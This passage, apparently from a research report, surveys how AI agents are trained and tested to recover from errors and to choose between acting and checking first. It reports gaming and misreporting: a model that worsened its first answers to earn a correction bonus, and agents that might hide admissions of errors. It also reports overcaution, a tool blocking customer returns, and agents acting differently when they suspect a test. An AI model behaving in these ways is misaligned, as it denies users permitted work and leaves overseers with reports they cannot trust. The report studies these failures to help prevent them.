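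That doesn't prove that fixing the inherited errors would close the gap. *Everything but the Software* (2026) points out that Pan and colleagues selected the clean versions instead of repairing faulty ones at random. The clean versions may have come from easier projects.

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, found that agent-written code can be harder for agents to build on, even when it passes its tests. They removed the contents of functions from existing projects, had agents rewrite them, and kept only the versions that passed the existing tests. Agents then attempted a further task, starting from either the rewritten code or the human original. They did worse with the agent-written version in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 percentage points.

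Complexity and other standard measures of code quality mostly did not explain the difference. Small differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors were better predictors. Some of these were probably errors that the tests had missed, in which case the two studies may largely agree. Together they suggest that such errors harm the next task more than untidy code does. Both studies used sequences of only two or three tasks, though, and poor structure may take longer to cause trouble.

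### What stops the accumulation

Checking between stages works well because it limits how far an error can spread. Suppose an agent doing the 1,000-step task repairs 80% of its errors, and each check passes all correct work and catches 90% of faulty work. Whenever work fails a check, the agent returns to the last saved state and tries again.

| When the agent checks | Chance that the final result is correct | Average work, compared with one run |
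|---|---|---|
| Never | 13.5% | 1 |
| Once, at the end | 61% | 4.5 |
| After every 100 steps | 80% | 1.2 |

The last column leaves out the work of checking and saving. The table also assumes that later checks never find errors that earlier ones missed, and that attempts are independent, which they usually aren't.

Each check should include the tests from earlier stages, as Pan and colleagues recommend. The agents in their experiment could not run those tests because the researchers had hidden them. An agent on a real project has the same problem when nobody has written a test for the behaviour it breaks, so adding a test after each stage lets later checks catch such breakage.

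Regular feedback can also keep code structure from getting worse, which general instructions did not do. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (2026), agents received reports on complicated functions while they worked. On SlopCodeBench, they went back and edited 87–94% of the reported functions, and erosion stayed at or below 0.022 at every stage.

Asking the model to check itself is less dependable. When Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck their running total at every turn, Gemma 3 models improved at first but then ran out of context sooner. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

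Starting a fresh context keeps the model from rereading its old mistakes. In the same experiment, models stayed accurate for longer when they saw only the most recent turns. Dropping earlier turns was easy there because the last total contained everything the model needed. An agent working on software may also need to know why it rejected an earlier design, so someone has to decide what to carry into the new context.

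But a fresh context doesn't repair files. The agents in SlopCodeBench started every stage with a fresh context, and their code still got worse. If the files contain the error, the agent has to roll them back or find and correct it. Rolling back is especially awkward for design mistakes because nearly every saved version may contain them. In the search tool, a copy saved at stage four still has the Python rules from stage one spread through the program. The agent can restructure the program or go back to the first stage, and both take less work at stage two than at stage five.

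## How to train an agent to choose between acting and checking

To choose well between acting at once and checking first, an agent must be able to repair its errors and to judge, before it acts, whether a repair would be possible. A coding agent that fixes every failed test may still delete the only backup, because practice with tests doesn't teach it which steps are irreversible. Several training methods improve repair, mostly by modest amounts. Training agents to judge whether an error can be repaired has proved harder, and a reward that penalizes delay, repair and lasting loss has only been proposed.

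### Why rewarding right answers doesn't teach repair

Early work on training models to correct themselves had them answer a question and then gave them one chance to revise, without feedback. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) found that two obvious training methods fail.

One method is to pair wrong answers with right ones and train the model to imitate the correction. After this training, a Gemini model fixed 59.8% of another model's faulty programs, up from 47.3%. But when it revised its own programs, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%, because it had learned to correct a fixed set of errors that differed from its own.

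The other approach is reinforcement learning with a reward for a correct second answer. On the training problems, a model can earn this reward by correcting a bad first answer, or by giving its best answer first and then repeating it. The models learned to repeat their first answer. Both answers improved during training, but the gap between them did not widen.

Kumar and colleagues' own method, SCoRe, has two stages. In the first, the model earns a reward for a correct second answer while a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model, so it can't succeed just by answering better the first time. In the second stage, both answers earn a reward, and the second also earns a bonus:

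bonus = α × (score of second answer − score of first answer)

A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, so the model gains α for fixing an error and loses α for changing a right answer to a wrong one.

On a set of maths problems, revising its answers lowered the original model's accuracy by 11.2 percentage points. After training with SCoRe, revising raised accuracy by 4.4 points, from 60.0% to 64.4%. Most of that 15.6-point improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. This happened on 1.4% of the problems, down from 15.8%, while the share on which the model corrected a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. On programming problems, most of the improvement came from correcting more wrong answers.

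### Practising recovery from a damaged state

Agents have a harder job than these models, because their mistakes change files and databases as well as text. ReflectPO, the method Li and Cai published in October 2026, lets an agent practise from the state its own mistakes have left behind. It works in five steps:

1. The agent attempts each training task eight times, and the software saves snapshots of the environment along the way.
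2. The software looks for points where runs that had been identical took different actions and ended with very different results. It also looks for loops, where an agent repeats the same actions and gets the same replies.
3. A stronger model compares a poor run with a better one, or examines the loop, and writes a hint about what to reconsider.
4. The software restores a snapshot of the poor run, usually from a few steps after the runs diverged. The agent reads the hint and carries on from there to the end of the task.
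5. The training update removes the hint, so the model learns to take the same actions without it.

The training objective gives credit to two kinds of action. An action in one of the original runs gets a credit equal to the average final reward of the runs that took it, minus the average for all runs that reached the same point. Suppose all eight runs reach a point where the agent has to set a budget in dollars. Four convert the currency first and average a reward of 0.75, while the other four don't and average 0.25. The overall average is 0.5, so converting gets a credit of +0.25 and not converting gets −0.25.

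Each action after a restart gets credit equal to the new run's final reward minus the final reward of the poor run it came from. If the poor run scored 0 and the new one scores 1, each of these actions gets +1 before ReflectPO rescales all the credits. Actions before the restart get no credit from the recovery, so training gives the agent no incentive to make the original mistake.

Li and Cai used ReflectPO to train two small Qwen3 models and tested them on two sets of tool-use tasks. The larger model's average score rose from 39.6 to 45.4, while the best of six other methods reached 42.8. ReflectPO scored about four points higher than Reinforce++, the ordinary reinforcement learning method it builds on. Roughly half of this gain came from assigning credit more precisely in the original runs, and the other half from practising recovery.

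The agent's recovery rate improved less than its score. Before training, the model recovered from 18.7% of its erroneous steps. Reinforce++ hardly changed that share, and ReflectPO raised it by a further 2.5 percentage points, so the trained agent still failed to recover from nearly four in five. ReflectPO also needs an environment that software can save and restore, which rules out training on most live systems.

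### Recovery training for graphical interfaces

Agents that operate desktops and websites often learn by imitating successful runs, which contain few examples of recovery. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) put such agents into faulty states and checked whether they returned to an earlier good one. EvoCUA-32B, a model trained specifically for computer use, did so less than 1% of the time. Explicitly telling the models to restore a given earlier state raised their success rate by about 18 percentage points on average, but by much less for specialised models like EvoCUA. Bang and colleagues suggest that training only on forward progress may weaken the ability to go back, which is plausible, though the models differ in other ways too.

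*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu et al., ICML 2026) presents a way to produce recovery examples in bulk. The software starts with four runs of a task and extends them over 32 rounds. In each round, it can branch off a successful run at a point where the agent often chooses a wrong action, which exposes new errors. It can also restart a failed run from an error and give the agent advice drawn from neighbouring runs. Other models then filter out the incorrect steps, and the model in training imitates the rest.

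To find out which examples help most, Bu and colleagues trained the same small model on different sets of 100,000 steps:

| Training data | Tasks completed after an error | Ordinary desktop tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations without recovery | 10.4% | 15.3% |
| Human demonstrations, 10% recovery from human errors | 11.5% | 16.1% |
| Human demonstrations, 10% recovery from agents' errors | 19.5% | 18.8% |
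| Agents' runs, 10% recovery from agents' errors | 22.1% | 21.4% |

Training on recovery from human errors hardly helped, probably because people and agents make different mistakes. People's errors in such data are often misplaced clicks that are obvious immediately. Agents also misjudge the plan or their own progress, and those errors may take several steps to show. Bu and colleagues used errors from agents other than the model they were training, so a model can apparently learn from errors that aren't its own, as long as they resemble the ones it makes.

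Adding more recovery data can make an agent worse. Of the proportions Bu and colleagues tried, 10% worked best, and a model trained with 30% recovery data did worse than one trained with none. Too many recovery examples can teach an agent to reconsider steps that were fine.

Training also didn't remove the disadvantage of noticing an error late. The larger of the two final models completed 41.8% of tasks when it took control one step after an error, but 33.2% when it took control five steps after. Noticing an error isn't enough to fix it. Two agents in the tests each recognised about a third of the errors, but one completed more than twice as many tasks as the other.

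### Estimating whether an action can be undone

Reinforcement learning researchers were working on judgement before language-model agents existed. In *Leave No Trace* (2017), Eysenbach and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do a task and to return to its starting position. While practising the return, the robot learned to estimate how likely it was to get back from any position. If its next action would make a return too unlikely, it abandoned the attempt and went back instead.

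In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021) estimated reversibility by training a model to predict which of two states from a recorded run came first. In an office agent's records, for example, a file may be open before it is closed or closed before it is open, so the order is hard to predict and the change is probably reversible. An email is always a draft before it is sent, so sending is probably irreversible. This method needs no human labels, but it can misjudge a reversible action that the agent happens to always do in the same order. For example, logging out looks irreversible if the agent always does it at the end of its work.

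*Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) combines an estimate of reversibility with an actual undo. For each action, the agent tracks how often it gets back to the earlier state within a set number of moves, and it receives a penalty for actions from which it rarely returns. If an action goes much worse than expected, the software puts the agent back where it was.

They tested the method only in two very small simulated worlds. In one, an agent crosses a grid of 48 squares beside a cliff. In the other, a taxi on a five-by-five grid collects and delivers a passenger. The full method cut falls from the cliff by 99.8% and illegal pick-ups and drop-offs by 99.9%. Testing the parts separately showed where the gain came from:

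| Agent | Cliff: average score | Cliff: falls per game | Taxi: average score | Taxi: illegal actions per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | −399.8 | 2.2 | −1,652.9 | 110.2 |
| Reversibility penalty only | −427.5 | 2.4 | −1,686.1 | 111.8 |
| Rollback only | −174.9 | 0.004 | −551.8 | 0.03 |
| Full method | −179.8 | 0.004 | −567.1 | 0.07 |

All of the improvement came from rollback, and the learned estimate made the results slightly worse. One reason may be that a fall sends the agent back to the start. If the agent falls from a square near the start, it can walk back within the two moves allowed, so the fall counts as reversible even though the agent loses 100 points. An estimate of whether the earlier state will return doesn't measure the harm done in the meantime.

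The taxi agent also doesn't seem to have learned much caution, and it had little reason to, because it could always undo its mistakes. With the full method, it rolled back 111.5 moves per game, about the number of illegal actions the ordinary agent took.

### Scoring an action before the agent takes it

The cautious alternative is to look for a way to undo each action before taking it. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, October 2026) does this without any training. Someone first records how to undo the effects of each tool that changes anything. When an agent proposes an action, the software searches these records for a sequence of steps that would reverse it and gives each step a score between 0 and 1.

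A step that restores the earlier state exactly scores 1, or slightly less if the record's author was unsure. Some steps count only if a condition holds at that moment, such as the booking still being open. A compensating step scores less because it can't restore everything. If the author's confidence is 0.9 and the step fails to restore 10% of the value, it scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If there is no remedy, the score is 0.

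The sequence gets the score of its weakest step, and the software blocks the action if that score is below 0.80 or if it finds no complete sequence. One irreversible effect is therefore enough to block an action, which seems right. But the rule ignores the number of steps. If a score of 0.81 meant an 81% chance of success, a sequence of five such steps would pass even though it would work only 35% of the time.

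Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. It raised the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. The gains were largest for weaker models on the airline tasks, but the two strongest models did worse on those tasks with POLAR. In the shop, it often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers may well have asked for.

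The results don't show that searching for a way to undo a change is useful. On the airline tasks, a version that accepted only exact inverses found almost none and so refused nearly every change, yet it improved the score about as much as the full version did. The scores also measure completed tasks, not prevented harm.

Reversibility alone doesn't determine whether an agent should act. Issuing a refund that a customer requested may be irreversible and still correct. The cost formula should also include the chance that the action is wrong and how much a check would reduce that chance.

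### Learning when a check is worth its cost

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) comes closest to training an agent to choose between acting and checking. The agent earns a reward for a correct result, and each check it makes beforehand reduces that reward by a set percentage. In the simplest game, one of several boxes contains a prize, and the agent can look inside a box or commit to one. If each look cuts the prize by 20%, an agent that is more than 80% sure of a box should commit to it, because looking first would leave at most 80% of the prize.

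Qwen3-8B, a small model, could usually work out the right choice when it was given the probabilities. It followed the best strategy in 94% of these games when the researchers supplied them and in 23% when they didn't.

In a more realistic task, the agent had to write code to read a data file. It could guess the file's format from the filename, test one feature of the format at a time, or run the code and see what happened. Each test and each run reduced the reward, by amounts that varied from task to task. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced an agent that always tested before running any code, even when a run reduced the reward less than a test did.

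Ding and colleagues then trained a separate, very small model to estimate the likely format from the file name, and gave its estimates to the agent. After the same kind of training, the agent now adjusted to the penalty for running code, testing first when the penalty was high and often skipping the tests when it was low. Its average reward rose slightly, from 0.259 to 0.268, although its accuracy fell from 99.7% to 99.1%.

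This suggests giving an agent explicit estimates of its error rate and of what it can undo, rather than relying on it to learn them from rewards. But the experiment covers only part of the problem, because failed runs did no lasting damage.

### A reward built from costs

The cost formula suggests a more complete reward. If A is the value of a finished task, the agent would receive

reward = A − V − (hS + R for each error undone) − (H for each error never undone)

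V is again the price of care, hS is the harm while an error stands, R is the cost of repair and H is the lasting loss. In the earlier data migration, acting at once leads to an average loss of $2,540, while rehearsing first, at a price of $1,000, reduces that to $1,635. In the sandbox, even a $1 check costs more than it saves. The same reward would therefore favour rehearsing the migration and acting at once in the sandbox, provided the agent can tell them apart, so nobody has to decide in advance how cautious the agent should be.

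This reward is a proposal. Li and Cai reward only the final outcome of a run, and Ding and colleagues penalize only tests and runs. Both leave out the hardest part, losses that appear after training has moved on.

Suppose each training episode of the migration ends the day it starts, but the errors that nobody undoes surface a month later. The training software then records no loss for those errors, so the average error appears to cost 0.90 × $1,500 = $1,350 instead of $6,350.

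| | Average cost recorded in training | Average real cost |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | $540 | $2,540 |
| Rehearse first | $1,135 | $1,635 |

The agent learns to skip the rehearsal, which costs the company an average of $905 more per migration. It may also learn not to look for hidden errors, because within the episode, finding and fixing one costs $500 or more, while leaving it alone costs nothing.

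One remedy is to make episodes longer, for example by giving the agent further tasks on the same files, so that its earlier errors make its later work harder. Another is to inspect the finished work thoroughly after the episode and penalize the agent for any errors found. If fully inspecting every run is impractical, the trainer can inspect a random one in ten and multiply the penalty by ten. The average penalty is then the same as if every run were inspected, but it varies more from run to run and still leaves out errors that the inspection misses.

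Very large losses are also hard to penalize in proportion to their size, because many training methods limit how much a single result can change the model. ReflectPO, for instance, caps its rescaled credits at 1 and −1. With such a cap, losing a customer database may count no more than missing a booking. A trainer may therefore need to forbid the worst actions instead of relying on penalties.

### Rewards that backfire

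If training gives a bonus for correcting mistakes, an agent can score higher by getting its first answer wrong. In SCoRe, repeating a right answer scores 2 in total, while correcting a wrong one scores 1 + α. Kumar and colleagues recommend an α above 1, which makes the correction worth more. The model didn't exploit this on the maths problems. It got 60.0% of its first answers right whether or not its training included the bonus.

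*Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026), which describes training a model to defend or revise its answers, reports that a model made its first answer worse to leave something to correct. The researchers now check that first-answer accuracy doesn't fall during training.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes a related failure. A model earned separate points for good habits and for correct answers, and its total reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The proposed fix is to reward good habits only when the final answer is correct. This would stop a model from earning points for useless checking, but not from making an easy error and then fixing it, since that run also ends with a correct answer.

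The cost-based reward avoids the problem because it gives no bonus for repair, so making an error and fixing it always leaves the agent worse off than making no error. But the agent may then get too little practice at repair, as happened when Kumar and colleagues rewarded only the second answer. Restarting from damaged states, as ReflectPO does, provides that practice without rewarding the agent for causing the damage.

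Penalties can also backfire if they punish a model for admitting errors. An agent that loses reward for writing "I deleted the wrong file" could learn to omit that sentence, which would delay detection and lower the recovery rate. The penalty should depend on the state of the files, regardless of what the agent writes. A trainer could also penalize an error less when the agent reports it than when an inspector finds it, as long as reporting an error never earns more reward than avoiding it. Both rules are proposals, and an agent might exploit the smaller penalty by reporting trivial errors.

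### Whether the judgement carries over to live systems

Most training takes place in sandboxes, where a restart repairs everything. An agent trained there may learn that every action is reversible, as the taxi's continued illegal moves suggest. Or it may learn to be careful only with the tools it practised on.

Models trained to repair their mistakes have also been able to do so on new, similar tasks. Kumar and colleagues trained their programming model on one set of problems and tested it on another, where revising its answers raised its accuracy by 12.2 percentage points. Li and Cai also trained and tested on different tool-use tasks, though all were simulated.

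Caution may carry over less well from one environment to another. In the experiments by Sorstkins and colleagues, the agent beside the cliff did best when it began by assuming that its actions were irreversible, while the taxi did best starting from the assumption that most could be undone, so an agent with either assumption built in would have been badly prepared for the other environment.

Training an agent on many file-deletion drills might mostly teach it to pass those drills. The agent may learn more from explaining to a user which steps in a plan can't be undone, who would be affected, and how long a backup will be kept. This is also a proposal, and it needs to be tested by comparing agents trained in each way.

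Trainers can also make some mistakes in sandboxes harder to undo. Some backups could expire during the task or turn out to be empty, and some deletions could take effect at once and others after 48 hours. Before acting, the agent would then have to find out whether it could undo the action, as it would on a live system.

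## How to test whether an agent chooses well

On most tests, an agent that deletes the right customer records by luck, without checking, gets the same score as one that checked first. A success rate alone therefore can't show whether an agent knows when to check before acting. A better test tracks what happens to each error and includes some versions of a task where the agent should act at once and others where it should check first.

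### One agent, three success rates

Suppose an agent succeeds on 70% of its tries, and its tries are independent. Five tries at a task give three very different success rates:

| Measure | Usual name | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the first try | pass@1 | 70% |
| Success in at least one of five tries | pass@5 | 1 − 0.3⁵ = 99.8% |
| Success in all five tries | pass^5 | 0.7⁵ = 16.8% |

The 99.8% applies when failed tries do no harm and there is a way to identify the successful one, as in a sandbox with good tests. The 16.8% applies when every try takes effect, such as when the agent handles the same kind of refund for five customers.

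Real agents show a smaller spread. Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026) ran eleven models eight times on each of the 45 auditing tasks in *FinancialAuditBench*. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 69% of single tries, close to the example agent's rate. But its rate for succeeding at least once in five tries was 85%, and its rate for succeeding all five times was 48%. As with repeated repairs, the tries were not independent, because some tasks were much harder for the agent than others.

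*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) explains that testers therefore have to work out each rate task by task and then average the results. Raising the auditing agent's average to the fifth power would give 16% instead of 48%. Small samples cause a further error. If an agent succeeds in six of eight runs of a task, raising 0.75 to the fifth power gives a 23.7% chance of five successes in a row, but this method overestimates the chance on average. An unbiased estimate is the share of all possible sets of five runs, drawn from the eight, that contain only successes. Here that is 6 of 56 sets, or 10.7%.

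The choice of measure can change which model looks best. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Kimi K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once, more than any other model, but its estimated rate of succeeding 20 times in a row was only 17.6%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single tries, at 58.3%, but second on 20 in a row, at 46.9%. Kimi K3 might suit a sandbox where tests reject its failures, but GPT-6 Astra would be safer on live accounts.

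### Following the errors

Even the single-try success rate doesn't measure first-pass reliability, because it includes tasks where the agent made an error and repaired it before finishing. Suppose two agents each complete 70 of 100 tasks. One makes an error in 30 tasks and repairs none. The other makes an error in 75 tasks and repairs 45. Their recovery rates are 0% and 60%. Neither the success rate nor the recovery rate shows whether the 30 errors each agent leaves behind are all spelling mistakes or include a deleted customer database.

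A tester who wants to know whether fast repair is enough should report the recovery rate, the detection latency and the loss from errors never undone. They should give the average loss and list the worst cases. A median latency leaves out the errors the agent never noticed, so it is more informative to report the share of all errors still unnoticed after one step, after ten steps and at the end of the run.

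An agent can also fail a recovery test because it can't do the task, rather than because it recovers poorly. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by running each task twice from the same random seed, once normally and once with a fault, and calculating the recovery rate only from pairs in which the normal run succeeded. In the main experiment, the fault is that a service carries out the agent's request, such as charging a card, but the agent receives an error instead of a confirmation.

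Two small Llama models succeeded in 83.5% of normal runs but only 46.7% of the matching runs with a fault. Software that just repeated the failed request duplicated its effect in 53.3% of runs, for example by charging a customer twice. Some services can use a unique key to recognise and ignore a repeated request. In the three workflows with such services, the agents recovered every time the request included a key. The same agent may therefore have a different recovery rate with different tools.

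### Princeton's reliability measures

In February 2026, Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University published the best-known attempt to measure reliability separately from accuracy. Their twelve measures cover four properties. Consistency is whether repeated runs give similar results, take similar steps and use similar resources. Robustness is whether the agent stays accurate when tools fail, data formats change or instructions are reworded. Predictability is whether the agent's confidence matches its results. Safety is how often and how badly the agent breaks rules.

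The final version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted five times each of 165 general research questions from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench.

The researchers score the consistency of outcomes on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, and 0.36 if four of the five succeed. An earlier version of the formula mistakenly gave zero to every task with a mixed result.

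In late November 2026, agents on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* ranged from 16.7% to 80.0% in accuracy, but only from 0.69 to 0.87 in overall reliability. Two agents with accuracies of 66.5% and 79.1% had the same reliability score, 0.84. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors on GAIA but no more reliable. The tracker did not yet include newer models such as Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

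Part of this gap comes from how the overall score is calculated. Robustness makes up a third of it, and all 15 agents scored between 0.84 and 0.99 on robustness, so that part had little room to improve. A high consistency score can also reflect consistent failure. The least accurate agent scored 0.80 for consistent outcomes, while an agent that was right about half the time scored 0.55.

The individual measures are more useful here, especially the one for whether an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures. It is the chance that the agent was more confident about a task it solved than about one it failed, so guessing scores 0.5. The most accurate agent scored 0.54, and the best score was 0.75. An agent that scored 0.54 would often check the wrong work if it relied on its confidence. But Rabanser and colleagues ask for this confidence after the agent has finished, whereas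 an agent choosing between acting and checking needs it beforehand.

None of the twelve measures tracks an agent's own errors from when they occur to when they are repaired. The closest one compares accuracy with and without tool faults, and most agents lost almost no accuracy. That is far better than the recovery rate in *UndoBench*, probably because the Princeton models are much stronger and a lost confirmation is harder to handle than an ordinary error message.

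### Predicting recovery when an error occurs

Duan and colleagues built ReCoF to predict which errors an agent will fix, basing it on the desktop runs in ReInBench. It receives the user's goal and up to five recent steps, ending with the error. The steps include the agent's reasoning, its actions and any screenshots.

The tool combines two kinds of judgement. A set of small statistical models, trained on earlier errors and their outcomes, uses the text and images to estimate how likely the agent is to fail to recover. A language model, GLM-5.3-Flash, reads the same steps and gives a yes-or-no verdict. A final formula weights each estimate according to that verdict and also accounts for which model runs the agent, because some models recover more often than others.

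Duan and colleagues trained and adjusted the tool on 787 errors, then tested it on 238 errors from other tasks.

| Model running the agent | Macro-F1 | Best other method | Unrecovered errors ReCoF missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.5% | 68.8% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% | 72.9% | 36% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 73.0% | 61.7% | 41% |

The F1 score for a class of errors combines the share of errors in the class that the tool finds with the share of errors it assigns to the class that belong there. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for recovered and unrecovered errors. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, ReCoF's lead is smaller than its variation between training runs, so asking a language model may work about as well. The results for Kimi K2.5 rest on only 18 unrecovered errors.

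The published rates imply that the agent failed to recover about one time in five when ReCoF predicted a recovery, compared with about two times in five without any prediction. ReCoF therefore roughly halves the risk of letting the agent continue, which is enough for some tasks. If a person needs five minutes to step in, at a cost of about $2.80, letting the agent continue saves money on average when an unrepaired error costs less than $14. If the error would cost $50,000, the expected loss is $10,000. These figures assume that nobody steps in later and that the agent does no further harm in the meantime.

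Of the errors that ReCoF predicted would last, about three in ten would have been repaired without help. Intervening in these cases wastes a few minutes of someone's time, which is usually a less serious mistake than leaving a lasting error alone.

Live use would be harder than this test. Duan and colleagues told ReCoF which step contained the error, which a person or another tool would normally have to find first, and they didn't test whether stepping in helped. As with the flight booking, no prediction justifies waiting if one of the agent's next few actions could be irreversible.

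### Existing tests with matched pairs

A tester can check whether an agent adjusts its caution to the situation by giving it two versions of a task that differ in one respect. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes 263 such pairs. In one version, the agent should carry out the request. In the other, a small change, such as a conflict between two records, means it should refuse or ask a question. The agent gets credit only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

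The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right. The models were hardly more careful when an action would change something. In the versions where they should have held back, they refused 63% of requests that would change data and 62% of requests that only asked for information. This is a bad sign for irreversible actions, though not direct evidence about them, because some of the changes were reversible.

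In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) varied whether mistakes could be undone in pairs of simulated robot tasks. In one pair, a robot arm moves objects around a table. An object that falls off is out of reach in one version and lands on a shelf within reach in the other. In the hardest setting, 95% of runs without the shelf ended with the object lost for good, compared with none with the shelf. Objects fell off equally often in both versions, which is good evidence that irreversibility caused the losses. But an agent that chooses well should be more careful when there is no shelf, so in a test of judgement, equal numbers of falls would be a failing result.

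### A matched test for acting and checking

A test of the choices in the cost formula could have an agent remove duplicate customer records from a database. Some apparent duplicates are different people, such as a father and son with the same name and address, and only their order histories distinguish them. Comparing the histories costs $20 in time and computing. Privacy rules forbid the agent from saving its own copy of the data.

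The tester prepares a standard version and three others, each with one change.

| Version | What the agent faces | Right behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Deletions can be undone for seven days, and a report after one minute names anyone deleted by mistake | Delete, read the report and restore any mistakes |
| Reversibility changed | Deletions are permanent | Compare the histories before deleting |
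| Detection latency changed | The report arrives after ten days | Compare the histories before the seven days run out |
| Feedback changed | The report gives only the number of deletions | Compare the histories before the seven days run out |

The instructions are the same in every version. The facts that differ between versions are in the database's settings and documentation, where the agent can look them up with almost no effort, and it should do so in every version. A second set of runs can state these facts in the instructions, to distinguish agents that didn't look them up from agents that knew them and went ahead anyway.

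The tester should also do the arithmetic beforehand to make sure each version has a clear right answer. Suppose the agent deletes a real customer in 30% of runs if it acts at once and in 5% if it compares the histories first. Restoring the customer costs $4, and losing the record for good costs $1,000. Comparing first saves an average of $1 per run in the standard version and $250 in the permanent one, so a $20 comparison is worthwhile only in the permanent version.

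The conversation before the task has to be the same too, because irrelevant details can change how careful an agent is. In *Redundant Checks Before Action* (2026), an agent had to open a door with a key that a register already listed as working. It inspected the key first in 14 of 48 runs, but in none of 48 runs that followed a short, unrelated exchange. It opened the door every time, so comparing success rates would have shown no difference.

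### Planting an error that surfaces late

None of these versions tests whether an agent finds an error that has been in the system for a while. To test that, the tester can plant one. For example, a script the agent must use could drop leading zeros from customer numbers, which merges customers 0123 and 123. Nothing looks wrong until the agent prepares invoices 40 steps later and one customer receives both bills. Because the tester knows when the error entered the data, nobody has to work that out afterwards. The run has to continue past the point where the damage appears, and a simulated clock can move the system forward a month in seconds.

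The weakness of this method is that models often find other people's errors more easily than their own. The tester should therefore also use faults that cause the agent's own actions to go wrong. For example, if a payment confirmation is lost, the agent may pay a second time. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes another such fault, a false "Saved" message for a change that never reached the server. It scores the run by comparing the server's actual data with lists of what the agent had to change and what it had to leave alone.

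The scoring should also account for when the evidence became available. In some tasks in *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026), the agent can discover an obstacle only by reading a particular part of the system. Starting such a task is reasonable, and the agent goes wrong only if it continues after reading about the obstacle.

### Scoring caution and speed

A needlessly cautious agent wastes money and time on comparisons, requests for approval and refusals in the standard version, while a reckless one fails to check its deletions in time in the other versions. The tester should score the choice separately from the result. With the figures above, an agent that makes permanent deletions without checking would delete only genuine duplicates in 70% of runs, even though it chose badly in all of them.

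The average costs in the standard and permanent versions show why both halves of a pair matter.

| How the agent behaves | Standard version | Permanent version | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always acts at once | $1.20 | $300 | 0% |
| Always compares first | $20.20 | $70 | 0% |
| Chooses by version | $1.20 | $70 | 100% |

Averaged over the two versions, always comparing costs $45.10 and choosing well costs $35.60. The difference looks modest because the permanent version accounts for most of the average cost. But an agent that does mostly reversible work would waste $19 on nearly every task if it always compared.

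An agent should earn no credit for what it writes about risk. *SEAM* (2026) gave agents that operate screens tasks in which confirming a request would harm someone. The agents carried out 18–51% of the harmful actions. For 81–89% of the actions they carried out, they had answered STOP when asked separately whether to proceed. They answered STOP 29–45% of the time when the important fact was on the current page, but only 2–14% of the time when it had appeared several screens earlier. The database test should therefore sometimes present the fact about permanent deletion well before the agent has to choose.

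### How many runs a rare loss requires

If an agent causes an unrecoverable loss in a share p of runs, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that p is below a given limit, a tester needs enough runs without such a loss that this chance is below 5% when p equals the limit. For a limit of 1%, that takes about 300 runs, as mentioned earlier.

| Loss rate to rule out | Runs needed with no loss |
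|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

A single loss raises the number of runs required from 299 to 473. An agent with a true loss rate of half a percent comfortably meets the standard, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 runs without a loss.

Whether a 1% failure rate is low enough depends on how much each failure loses. If a failure loses $50,000, 299 runs without a failure rule out only an average loss above $500 per run. Lowering that limit to $5 would take about 30,000 runs without a failure.

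Running the same few tasks many times doesn't solve the problem. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. Treating all 400 runs as separate tasks made the average success rate look almost three times as precise as it was. The same applies to losses. If an agent always destroys data on certain tasks and never on others, 300 clean runs, ten on each of 30 tasks, show with 95% confidence only that fewer than 9.5% of tasks are dangerous.

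A tester can learn more from each run by putting the agent in a dangerous situation every time. If an agent encounters a permanent deletion in one real task out of 50, and completes 299 different test tasks involving permanent deletions without a loss, its overall loss rate from such deletions is below about 1 in 5,000. This result depends on how accurate the estimate of one in 50 is and how closely the test tasks resemble the real ones. It also doesn't cover dangers the tester didn't think of.

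### When an agent suspects a test

An agent may behave differently if it thinks it is being tested. It may be more careful than usual, which makes it look safer than it is, or less careful because it believes nothing it does is real, as when Anthropic's models mistook real systems for simulations. This is a particular problem for tests of reversibility, because a tester can reset a sandbox. An agent that recognises the sandbox and skips the check has arguably judged correctly, but the tester learns little about what it would do with live data.

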